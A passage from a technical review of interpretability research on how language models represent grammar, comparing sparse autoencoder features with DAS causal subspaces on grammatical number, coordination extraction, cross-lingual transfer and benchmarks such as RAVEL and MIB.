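All the training phrases belong in the top left or bottom right cell, so the decisive comparison is between the other two. If the coordinate at "and" represents the relation between events, "took an axe and" should lie towards the extractable end and "is smart and" towards the other. If it represents whether there is an object, their positions should be reversed. Boguraev and Mahowald have published all the corpus chunks with their values, which could provide many more examples. Passages such as "opened the door and", in which an object precedes a natural second step, would be especially informative.

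Other languages offer another way to separate these explanations. *Causal Drawbridges* covers only English, but *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies DAS to filler-gap sentences in seven languages, including German and Dutch. In German and Dutch, verbs come at the end of embedded clauses, so the German equivalents of "baked cookies and" and "went home and" both have a verb directly before "and". A difference at "and" therefore could not come from having a noun instead of an adverb just before it, although the object would still be present earlier in the clause. This word order also puts the gap before the second verb instead of after it, so the researcher would have to measure the prediction at a different point.

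## Grammatical number studied with each method

English grammatical number is a simpler test case than extraction from coordinated phrases, because most nouns are clearly singular or plural and a present-tense verb has to match its subject. Research with SAE features suggests that language models mark only the plural, while DAS studies describe number as a position along a single direction that works across languages. Both descriptions may be accurate, but each depends on the choice of unit.

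SAE research on agreement began with circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) found SAE circuits of fewer than 250 components for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B. Solinsky and Pakhomov build on that work and ask how these models represent number.

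### Measuring agreement in Pythia-70m

Solinsky and Pakhomov used four sets of sentence pairs that differ only in the number of the subject. Three come from Marks and colleagues. They wrote the fourth set, 200 pairs containing long relative clauses, with the help of ChatGPT.

| Sentence set | Example | Next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The men in the park | men |
| Relative clause | The men that the dog sees | men |
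| Long relative clause | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |
| Inside the relative clause | The men that the dog | dog |

SAEs were trained on the output of every attention and feed-forward layer of Pythia-70m, and on its embedding and unembedding matrices.

To measure agreement, they compared the model's probabilities for the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. They used many verbs because a feature could affect a single pair, such as "has" and "have", for reasons unrelated to number, such as the use of "have" in the perfect tense. For each verb they calculated log [*p*(singular form) / *p*(plural form)], then added up the results with more weight on likely verbs. The weight is −1 divided by the logarithm of the two forms' combined probability, so a pair with a combined probability of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with 0.0001. Unlikely verbs count less because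 they are unreliable. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct form, "shoot", only 0.00005. Further factors lower the score of an intervention that makes verbs more or less likely in general instead of changing their form.

The interventions replace a feature's strength at the subject noun with its strength in the partner sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov report the effect as a share of the normal difference between the two sentences. Suppose the measure is 2 after the singular subject and −1 after the plural one. If giving "men" the feature strength of "man" raises the plural value from −1 to 0.8, the effect is 1.8/3, or 0.6.

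Several SAE features respond to plural nouns. One responds most strongly to people and organizations ("women", "workers", "companies"), another to objects ("lamps", "buckets") and a third to religion, art and learning ("saints", "songs", "textbooks"). Some of these divisions may come from the SAE dictionary, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together.

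Among the features that affect the verb's number, the most important one promotes singular verbs. It is active by default where a verb is expected, and a plural subject suppresses it. Other features promote plural verbs, but they matter less.

### A feature that promotes plural verbs but does not track the subject

Feature 4:mlp:961 shows why an intervention with a large effect can be misleading. The name means feature 961 of the feed-forward part of layer 4, counting from zero. Setting the feature to a high value at the last word of the relative-clause sentences strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs, so it looked like a feature for plural agreement.

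Solinsky and Pakhomov then examined how strongly the feature activates without intervention. In "The men that the dog sees", the next verb has to agree with "men", but the feature's activation depends on whether "dog" is singular or plural. The model therefore does not use the feature for this agreement, although later layers respond when researchers activate it artificially.

After this discovery, they required a feature's ordinary values to form two separate groups, one for contexts where the proposed label applies and one for contexts where it doesn't. If the values for singular and plural subjects overlap heavily, later layers cannot recover the subject's number from the feature. They measured the separation with Cliff's delta, which for a plural feature is the share of singular-plural comparisons in which the plural value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. They required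 an absolute value of at least 0.7. Without ties, a delta of 0.7 means the plural value is higher in 85 per cent of comparisons, so the rule still permits some overlap.

An interchange intervention already includes a version of this check. Feature 4:mlp:961 should activate about equally on "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", so swapping its values between them would change very little. The misleading result arises only when the researcher sets the feature to a value that the model would not produce in that context.

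A different feature, 4:attn:429, does carry the number of "men" to the verb. When the subject is plural, the model copies this feature onto every token of the relative clause. After "The boys that the mother", for example, the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature still promotes a plural verb. Removing it there increased the model's preference for singular verbs. This is good evidence that the feature matters in ordinary processing, since removing it corrects an error the model is prone to make.

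### The case for a privative plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models represent number as a privative opposition in which only the plural is marked. Their main evidence is that almost all the noun features that affect the verb are high for plurals and low for singulars, and that removing plural marking from a noun usually has a larger effect than adding it. The conclusion fits a long tradition in linguistics that treats the plural as the marked member.

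The analysis was repeated on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the effect of the strongest plural feature in each model. "Removed" means that a plural noun received the feature strength of its singular partner, and "added" means the reverse.

| Sentence set | Pythia-70m, removed | Pythia-70m, added | Gemma-2-2B, removed | Gemma-2-2B, added | Llama-3.1-8B, removed | Llama-3.1-8B, added |
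|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Inside the relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first reason holds fairly well in the larger models. Their embedding matrices have fewer features for grammatical number than Pythia's, and all of these are plural except one singular feature in Llama, which affects the verb inside relative clauses. Singular noun features also appeared in Pythia with the long relative clauses. The second reason fails for Llama, where adding the main plural feature has a larger effect than removing it in all three sentence sets.

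The asymmetry is also weaker evidence for a privative opposition than it seems. If the model's preference changed in proportion to the feature's strength, adding and removing the feature would have equal effects. The asymmetry therefore means that the response is not proportional, which could be true whether or not the model represents the singular separately.

Suppose singular nouns lie at 0 on some scale, plural nouns lie at 1, and the model produces a plural verb only above 0.8. An intervention that shifts nouns by 0.6 moves a plural noun down to 0.4, which makes the verb singular, but moves a singular noun up only to 0.6, which leaves the verb unchanged. A threshold of 0.2 would produce the opposite asymmetry, as in Llama. The two cases differ in how much evidence the model needs to produce a plural verb. A high threshold makes the singular the default, but 0 could still be a value that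 the model actively assigns to singular nouns.

The asymmetry between removing and adding features may also arise partly because the dictionary splits the plural across several features. In Pythia, eight features affect the verb after relative clauses. Their separate effects add up to 3.60 when each is removed, but only to 0.79 when each is added. This could happen if the model needed several of these features together to produce a plural verb, since removing any one would then have much of the effect of removing them all, while adding one alone would have little effect. Llama relies mainly on one feature and does not show the asymmetry. However, Gemma also has one dominant feature and does show it, so splitting cannot be the whole explanation.

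### Why a sparse code may favour a privative description

The first reason, the lack of singular noun features, depends more directly on the method. Solinsky and Pakhomov link their interpretation to SAE training, which discourages negative strengths. If a number feature is high for plurals and close to zero for singulars, they infer that the model marks the plural. But a dictionary trained this way can describe an equipollent contrast with the same pattern.

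If a model has one direction for singular nouns and another for plural nouns, an SAE could learn three features, "noun", "singular" and "plural", two of which are active at every noun. It could also build the singular direction into the "noun" feature and learn a "plural" feature that replaces the singular component with the plural one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors equally well. For 70 singular and 30 plural nouns, the first needs 200 active entries and the second needs 130 (100 for "noun" and 30 for "plural"). A dictionary with only "noun" and "singular" features would need 170. Training for few active features therefore favours a separate feature for only the rarer number, even though the model has a direction for each. This is a form of the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found with spelling.

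This argument is about what could happen, and some of Solinsky and Pakhomov's checks are evidence against a strong version of it. They tested every feature in the embedding dictionaries for Gemma (16,384 features) and Llama (32,768), so a faulty shortlist does not explain the lack of singular features. Their SAEs also learned singular features elsewhere, including the main verb feature and one that responds to singular subjects at the word after the noun. A non-negative dictionary can therefore represent the singular when doing so helps reconstruction.

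None of these checks removes the pressure itself, though. The researchers trained SAEs on an untrained copy of Pythia-70m, but compared only how well the dictionaries rebuilt the vectors and did not check for number features. A more informative control would be a dictionary that allows negative strengths, such as AbsTopK, trained on the same vectors. If number then appeared as one feature with positive values for plurals and negative values for singulars, the privative description would have come from requiring strengths to be nonnegative.

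English spelling is a further complication, because plural nouns and singular verbs usually end in "-s", and these are also the forms with the most important features. Spelling can't be the full explanation, since the noun features also respond to "men", "children" and "people". Still, the analysis would be worth repeating in a language whose singular nouns have their own ending.

### Evidence from neurons and older networks

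Yao and colleagues studied number in Pythia-1b without an SAE. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much each supports the correct verb, then narrowed the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Swapping this circuit's values between singular and plural sentences produced 83 per cent of the effect of changing the subject.

Ten of the neurons operate at the subject. Yao and colleagues compared their average values on 447 pairs of nouns and 144 words that are not nouns. One neuron in layer 9 averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. The other nine follow the same pattern, with about the same values for singular nouns as for words without number. Comparing only singular and plural nouns would not have shown this, because it provides no baseline.

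This result supports the privative account, but neurons, like SAE features, cannot take strongly negative values. GELU, the activation function in these models, never gives a value below about −0.17, so none of these neurons could have signalled the singular that way. Their singular averages are close to that minimum. A separate neuron could still have signalled the singular, and the ranking should have been able to find one, but none made the final list. For the subject, the list covers only the second layer onwards. Yao and colleagues left out the first feed-forward block because disabling it damaged predictions too much, and they suspect that the model builds its representation of number there.

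At the point where the model predicts the verb, however, one neuron averages 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, while another averages −0.05 after plural subjects and 1.67 after singular ones. Singular and plural each have their own positive signal, so the contrast looks equipollent. Solinsky and Pakhomov likewise found both singular and plural verb features.

The attention head carries information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb. When Yao and colleagues applied DAS to the head's output, a single direction had about the same effect as all 256 dimensions (71 and 68 per cent, respectively). This direction thus connects neurons that mark only the plural with neurons that mark both singular and plural.

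There is better evidence that the singular is a default. The models that Yao and colleagues studied all went through a stage early in training, before they had learned agreement, when they always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a similar default in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. They separated the subject's contribution from that of the network's bias terms, which are constants that do not depend on the input. With only the bias terms' contribution, the network chose the singular verb almost every time in sentences such as "The boys near the car". Frequency does not explain this, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms.

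However, singular nouns apparently provide some evidence of their own, in addition to the default. When Jumelet and colleagues left out all the bias terms and kept only the subject's contribution, the LSTM still chose the correct verb for 84 to 91 per cent of singular subjects. This is a reason to test the models in the SAE study in the same way, but it does not refute the privative account, because those models have a different architecture.

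### One direction for several languages

Some of the features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m extend beyond English. One promotes the plural verbs "are" and "have", as well as French "sont", Italian "hanno" and Portuguese "são". Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had already used SAEs to look for grammatical features across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai, Mahowald and Steuer cite that work as evidence that languages share such features and circuits. They chose DAS for their own study because SAE features vary between training runs and can look meaningful even in untrained models.

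The experiments use two models designed for many languages, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and two Llama 3.2 models, which learned languages other than English from general web text. The fifteen languages tested include English, Galician, Farsi and Korean. Not every construction suits every language, so the experiments cover number agreement in twelve languages, the choice between "he" and "she" in thirteen, and filler-gap sentences in seven.

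The causal-subspace study trained a one-dimensional direction on English pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", then swapped the values along that direction between two Italian sentences, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola". If the predicted Italian verb changes from "è" to "sono", the English direction also controls number in Italian. The study repeated this for every pair of languages, with a separate direction for each layer and position and 100 test pairs per language.

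One control used unrelated next words, as in *CausalGym*, and another applied the directions to the other two constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in both controls for every construction, model and position. A further test changed the verbs, for example from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". Number directions still transferred, but for filler-gap sentences, transfer was in most cases not significantly stronger than with unrelated words.

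The last test changes only the word to be predicted, so it is less demanding than Kumon and Yanaka's, but the study is more demanding in that changing the language replaces the entire vocabulary. Transfer exceeded the controls even between languages with different scripts, so the directions are unlikely to depend on particular words, although the sentence templates stay closely matched.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues used a database of syntactic properties to measure the distance between languages. For each standard deviation of distance, the odds score for number fell by 0.43 to 0.58, depending on the position in the sentence. It fell by 0.32 to 0.50 for pronouns and by 0.54 to 1.04 for filler-gap sentences.

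They argue that this pattern is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the directions merely match words with their translations. The evidence is only partial, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share related words and tokens, as is clear from the study's own figures, and the data are too limited to separate these influences.

In mGPT, some languages were both good sources of directions for other languages and good targets for directions from them. These tended to be the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. The amount of training text seemed to matter less than similarity for number and filler-gap sentences, but for pronouns its correlation with transfer was 0.72, close to the 0.85 for similarity. With only seven to thirteen languages per construction, we can't draw firm conclusions from these differences.

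### The dual and a decisive intervention

A shared direction for number does not show how many number categories a language has. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which is not in their sample. Arabic has a dual, a form for exactly two things, so an English direction might transfer less well to it, but DAS would not show that the dual was the reason.

Suppose Arabic singular nouns have a coordinate of 1 along the direction and plural nouns have a coordinate of 5. Dual nouns could also have a coordinate of 5 and differ from plurals only in directions orthogonal to this one. Swaps between singular and plural would then work perfectly without revealing that the model distinguishes dual from plural. An SAE might learn a separate feature for the dual without researchers specifying the distinction in advance, provided the form is frequent enough in the training text.

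A DAS coordinate also cannot show whether the plural is privative, because its zero point is arbitrary. In a swap between the two sentences of a minimal pair, removing the plural value is the same operation as inserting the singular value.

To separate them, a researcher has to set the coordinate of a plural noun to a neutral value, do the same with a singular noun, and measure the preference for singular verbs each time. The neutral value could come from the non-nouns that Yao and colleagues used, or from nouns such as "sheep", whose form does not show number. These words may differ from ordinary nouns in other ways, so it would be sensible to compare several neutral values.

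Neutralizing number in singular nouns can show whether a model marks the singular or treats it only as the absence of plural marking. Its preference for singular verbs should weaken if it marks the singular and stay the same if it does not. Plural nouns cannot distinguish the two accounts, because the models choose singular verbs by default and removing the plural should therefore lead to more singular verbs under either one.

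This test requires a direction that can take values on both sides of neutral. Setting a plural SAE feature to zero at a singular noun would have almost no effect whichever account is right, because the feature is already close to zero there.

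## Tests of both methods on the same tasks

The studies of grammatical number used different models, sentences and measures for each method, so we can't use them to determine which unit captures a property better. To compare the units, researchers have to apply both methods to the same variable in the same model. Two benchmarks do this, mostly with facts about cities, multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. *CausalGym* covers grammar but doesn't test SAE features.

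### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the rest. Llama2-7B completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". They take part of the activation vector at "Tokyo" in another sentence and insert it at "Paris". If that part represents only the continent, the first answer should become "Asia" and the second should stay "French".

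The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the source's value. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values. The final score is the average of the two, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50.

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Every method intervenes in the residual stream at the entity's last token, and the test uses either entities or sentence templates absent from training.

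| Method | Training signal | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations, then labels to select | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | Activations, then labels to select | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe (adversarial) | Labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Single dimensions ("neurons") | Model output | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Model output | 56.5 | 57.3 |
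| Multi-task DAS | Model output, including the other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE features score no higher than leaving the model unchanged. For new cities, swapping the features changed the target attribute in only 23.7 per cent of cases and preserved the other attributes in 81.9 per cent. DAS changed the target in 73.0 per cent and preserved the others in 51.3 per cent. Multi-task DAS, whose loss also penalizes changes to the other attributes, changed the target in 57.1 per cent and preserved the others in 89.8 per cent.

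The ranking closely follows the training signals. The probe and DAS both use labels to learn a subspace, but only DAS also uses the model's output, and it scores 6 to 8 points higher. Ordinary DAS trains on the Cause score, which is half of the result, and the multi-task version trains on both halves. The comparison is a fair test of control over the model, but a weaker test of whether a unit corresponds to something in the model, since an autoencoder learns its features for a different purpose.

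The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues trained them on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per type of entity, and because the swap replaces the activation vector with a reconstruction, so any reconstruction error counts against the features. DAS could use far larger subspaces than in the grammatical studies. Huang and colleagues tried 32 to 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, and 512 or 2,048 worked best for most attributes.

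### Why the verb results say little about grammar

Two of the verb attributes, "past tense" and "singular", are forms of individual verbs rather than grammatical categories. The task is to complete lists such as "write: wrote; look: looked", and each of the 986 verbs has its own answer. A successful swap of past tense would change the verb but not the tense, so the model would give "sealed" instead of "walked" while still giving "walks" as the singular form.

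No method separates a verb's tense from its other attributes well, which is not surprising, since "walked" and "walks" both depend on which verb it is. On new verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92.0 per cent of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 11.9 per cent. Multi-task DAS changed the tense in only 1.2 per cent but preserved the other attributes in 88.4 per cent. SAE features behaved like ordinary DAS, with 87.3 and 15.4 per cent. Each method's two scores average between 44 and 52 per cent, near the score for doing nothing.

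### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, gave the autoencoders better conditions by using large public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and training a mask to select the features. Their benchmark has a separate track for causal variables, in which the researcher names a variable that the model might compute and a method must locate it. This track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy.

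One variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. If the correct answer is fourth in the base and second in the source, replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model name the letter of the base's second choice. Another variable is the carried one in addition. The units add up to more than nine in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The city attributes come from *RAVEL*.

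The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Single dimensions | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
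| Answer position, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carried one, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carried one, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every case except the carried 1 in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues consider all results to be at chance. They call DAS a "skyline" for the unsupervised methods, since it is the only method that learns its units from the variable itself. More surprisingly, SAE features do no better than the single dimensions they are meant to improve on. The difference is 1 to 4 points for the city attributes and 8 to 12 for answer position.

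Principal components are unsupervised, like SAE features, but have no threshold, so comparing the two helps test whether the threshold explains why SAE features lag behind DAS. SAE features score 1 to 3 points higher than principal components on the city attributes, but 8 to 17 points lower on a set of school science questions. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the lag, although SAE features and principal components also differ in other ways, such as the number of units.

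The failure to find the carried one in Gemma is reassuring in one respect, because a method flexible enough to create any effect it was trained on should have succeeded there too. Only Llama shows some sign of the variable, possibly because Gemma splits numbers into single digits and Llama does not.

Supervised methods can still be improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the one team that entered this track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. A non-linear projection can fit more patterns than a direction can, so control tasks like those in *CausalGym* would be even more useful for testing it. The benchmark has 100,000 training examples for the city attributes, whereas Kumon and Yanaka, whose DAS directions failed on new vocabulary, used 200 per construction.

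### How much the selection of features matters

DAS produces one subspace for each variable, but an autoencoder produces thousands of features, so researchers must choose which ones to swap. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the features and kept those with large weights. Mueller and colleagues trained a yes-or-no mask over the features to maximize the score directly. Their SAE results therefore also depend on supervision, although the mask can only choose among existing directions.

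Neither study tried both selection methods on the same autoencoder, so the evidence on whether selection matters is indirect. SAE features scored 8 to 9 points below DAS on city attributes with the classifier, and about 9 points below it in both Gemma and Llama with the mask. The models, autoencoders and exact attributes differ, but there is no sign that better selection closes the gap. Selection may matter more for principal components, which scored about 14 points below SAE features with the classifier but only 2 points below them with the mask.

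Selection can also change what a set of features appears to do. For the biological category of physical objects, SAE features changed the target in 7.9 per cent of cases in one test and 70.0 per cent in the other (the Cause score), while the isolation score fell from 94.2 to 39.9 per cent. The average of the two scores rose only from 51 to 55. Huang and colleagues tuned the selection separately for each attribute, and larger sets of features generally have a stronger effect but isolate the target less well. Judged by the Cause score alone, the autoencoder could seem to have no features for the category in the first test and good ones in the second.

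*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, includes a version of *RAVEL* that also trains a mask. Recent scores for Gemma-2-2B are around 0.7. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009 over five training runs. These scores are not comparable with the 48.6 from 2024, which comes from a different model, autoencoder and selection method.

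Differences between similar autoencoders are hard to measure this way. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated one autoencoder five times and found that a single comparison is reliable only if the Cause scores differ by more than 0.075. A difference of 0.004 is enough for the combined score. Noise of this size can't explain a 9-point gap between DAS and SAE features.

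Absorption also probably doesn't explain the gap. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that reduces both splitting and absorption, but the *RAVEL* score stays about the same. Splitting makes individual features harder to interpret, but it may barely reduce control because a mask can select all the fragments of a split feature together.

### Simple baselines for probing and steering

Classification requires only reading a property from a vector, without intervening on the model. On 113 such tasks, Chanin reports an average accuracy of 76 per cent with one feature of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder and 80 per cent with five. On an older collection of five datasets, the figures are 72 per cent with one feature and 85 per cent with five. Whether concepts seem to have their own features therefore depends heavily on which ones the researcher tests.

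These scores do not include a probe on the full activation vector, but Chanin notes that recent work has questioned the quality of autoencoders compared with supervised baselines. The first-letter tests described earlier are consistent with this, since no published autoencoder had features that matched a linear probe. In *RAVEL*, where the probe's subspace also has to control the output, SAE features score the same as the probe on new entities and 4 points lower on new templates.

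For steering, Mueller and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which SAE features do poorly against simple baselines. Selecting features helps much more in steering than it seems to in the swapping tests, as the results of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed, but prompting the model still works better.

### Autoencoders trained with labels

If labels are the main advantage of DAS, adding them to an autoencoder should help. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Each concept is a word and its position, such as "actor as subject". The paper compares an ordinary TopK autoencoder with one that has an extra loss term tying features to these concepts. Feature quality is the probability that a feature activates more strongly on a sentence with its concept than on one without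 it, so 50 per cent is chance.

| Model | Quality, TopK | Quality, with labels | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
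| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.1% |

Labels improved the features in all six models and reduced explained variance by at most 1.4 points. Both autoencoders have a threshold, so a threshold does not prevent a feature from matching a grammatical concept. The unsupervised features were already good in the last three models, which are language models; the other three produce sentence embeddings. But the test sentences follow a fixed template and contain only 159 concepts, so they are far easier than ordinary text. The test also measures only whether features detect a concept, whereas DAS's advantage in the benchmarks is in controlling the model's behavior.

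To build a third autoencoder without training it, the study fitted a model in which each word and each role, such as subject or object, has its own vector, and then calculated a feature for every combination of word and role. These features explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, with a quality of at least 94.9 per cent. A dictionary may therefore contain "actor as subject" and "chef as subject" without any single feature for "subject", even though the role has a consistent representation. The same word and role vectors also predicted the effects of swapping activation vectors between sentences with different subjects, with correlations above 0.999.

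### Autoencoders built from subspaces

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction, whereas the causal subspaces in *RAVEL* have many. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the single direction with a group of directions that share a threshold, and kept the training unsupervised.

Single directions can provably be an inefficient way to cover a set of related values such as the months. If a property varies in two dimensions and only one feature may be active for it, halving the permitted error at least doubles the lower bound on the number of features needed. In three dimensions, it quadruples the bound.

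One test in GPT-2 compared groups of six directions with three kinds of ordinary autoencoder that had the same total number of directions. For ten families of words, such as weekdays, colours and animals, average absorption was 23.9 per cent with groups and at least 46.4 per cent with the ordinary autoencoders. Part of this difference may come from scoring a whole group against individual features. In a second test, every method could use up to six directions to identify which member of the family was present. Groups reached 86.2 per cent accuracy, and the best ordinary autoencoder reached 68.9 per cent.

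Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised family absorption to 43.4 per cent, almost as high as in ordinary autoencoders. Since the threshold and the lack of labels stayed the same, the increase is good evidence that the number of dimensions matters. It mattered less for first letters, where average absorption rose only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent.

The groups can also control the output. In Mistral-7B, removing the weekday group's component from the activation vector reduced the probability of a weekday name from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent in prompts that called for one. In other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised that probability from 5.0 to 80.1 per cent, while adding random vectors or vectors from the month group raised it to at most 12.0 per cent. Dalili and Mahdavi did not run DAS on the same task, so we don't know how close these effects come to those of a supervised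 subspace.

The groups reconstruct activations slightly less well and are harder to describe, with a description score of 83.2 per cent compared with 86.3 to 88.4 per cent. A group also has no preferred axes, so a researcher who finds the right subspace still does not know what each coordinate means.

### Subspaces found without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) dropped both the labels and the threshold. Its method rotates the activation space and divides it into orthogonal subspaces. It adjusts the rotation so that, within each subspace, every activation vector has a close neighbour. When two subspaces still share too much information, the method merges them.

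Many properties have values that exclude one another. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "under", but not both. Suppose a plane contains three such values, each with its own direction, and a separate axis contains two values of another property. All activation vectors lie along three lines and have close neighbours when projected onto the plane, but they spread out when projected onto a plane that mixes the two properties.

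Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on tasks for which earlier research had worked out what GPT-2 computes, such as the name task with Mary and John. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (all subspaces contributed equally) to nearly 1 (a single subspace had all the effect). Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal components, and 0.21 for random subspaces.

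The lead over SAE clusters is not uniform. On two of the five tests, the clusters had the more concentrated effect before adjusting for subspace size. Huang and Hahn also report their method with the settings that scored best on these tests, which gives it some advantage. Still, finding a subspace that controls the output evidently does not require labels. Their method, like the grouped autoencoders, was not compared with DAS.

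The main obstacle to using the method for grammar is the size of its subspaces. It starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, but Huang and Hahn expect properties with only a few values to occupy much smaller ones. Grammatical number in English has two values, so the method would probably put it in a subspace with other information.

### From cities to grammar

Only one of these tests, the one with sentences about actors and chefs, involves a grammatical relation, and it does not include DAS. The others use facts, arithmetic, names, dates and the spelling or identity of words. Some of their lessons apply to any material: a method trained on the evaluation metric will tend to score best, selecting features is a form of supervision, and a strong effect on the target means little if other properties also change.

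The size of the gap between DAS and SAE features on *RAVEL* is less likely to carry over to grammatical tasks. *RAVEL* has 158 countries, so an autoencoder might need many features to represent a city's country. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one dominant plural feature in Gemma and Llama, and a single DAS direction is enough to change the verb's number. The gap could therefore be much smaller for number, except where absorption interferes. For extraction from coordinated phrases, there may be no suitable SAE feature to select.

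Researchers could build a grammatical version of *RAVEL* with existing tools. With "the actress" as the base and "the kings" as the source, swapping number should change the next verb from "is" to "are", but any later pronoun that marks gender should stay feminine. They could run this test in Gemma-2-2B, once with a DAS direction and once with the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov have identified. The odds scores in *CausalGym* correspond only to the Cause half of such a test, so they do not show whether a direction for number also changes gender or the noun itself.

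## What each result supports about what a model represents

When researchers write that a model represents plural number, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Information: the activation vector carries information about number | A classifier or coordinate that predicts number on new text |
| Use: the model relies on this information | An intervention, with values that occur in ordinary text, that changes the output |
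| Unit: number is a separate part of the model's processing | An intervention that changes number and leaves other properties alone |
| Label: the property is number and not something that accompanies it | Items on which number and its rivals come apart |

A probe supports only the information claim. DAS and feature removal are meant to test the use claim, but researchers often word their conclusions as if they had also established the unit and the label.

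### Information is cheap

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information as the drop in uncertainty about one variable after learning another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

*H* is the entropy, or average surprise. If half of all subjects are plural, the uncertainty about grammatical number is 1 bit. If a coordinate predicts number correctly 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally common for singular and plural subjects, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the coordinate carries 0.53 bits of information about number.

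Almost any property of a text passes this test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a transformer with random weights, two different inputs almost never produce the same activation vectors, ignoring rounding. The vectors at a layer therefore carry information about everything that can be worked out from the text, including how often it contains the letter "e". If a simple probe succeeds, it also shows that the information is easy to extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's score depends on the classifier and data as well as on the model.

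Philosophers therefore require more than information for representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria: the activations bear information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Yetman also requires use, but not the possibility of error. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink because nobody uses that information to find their way.

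### Causal abstraction

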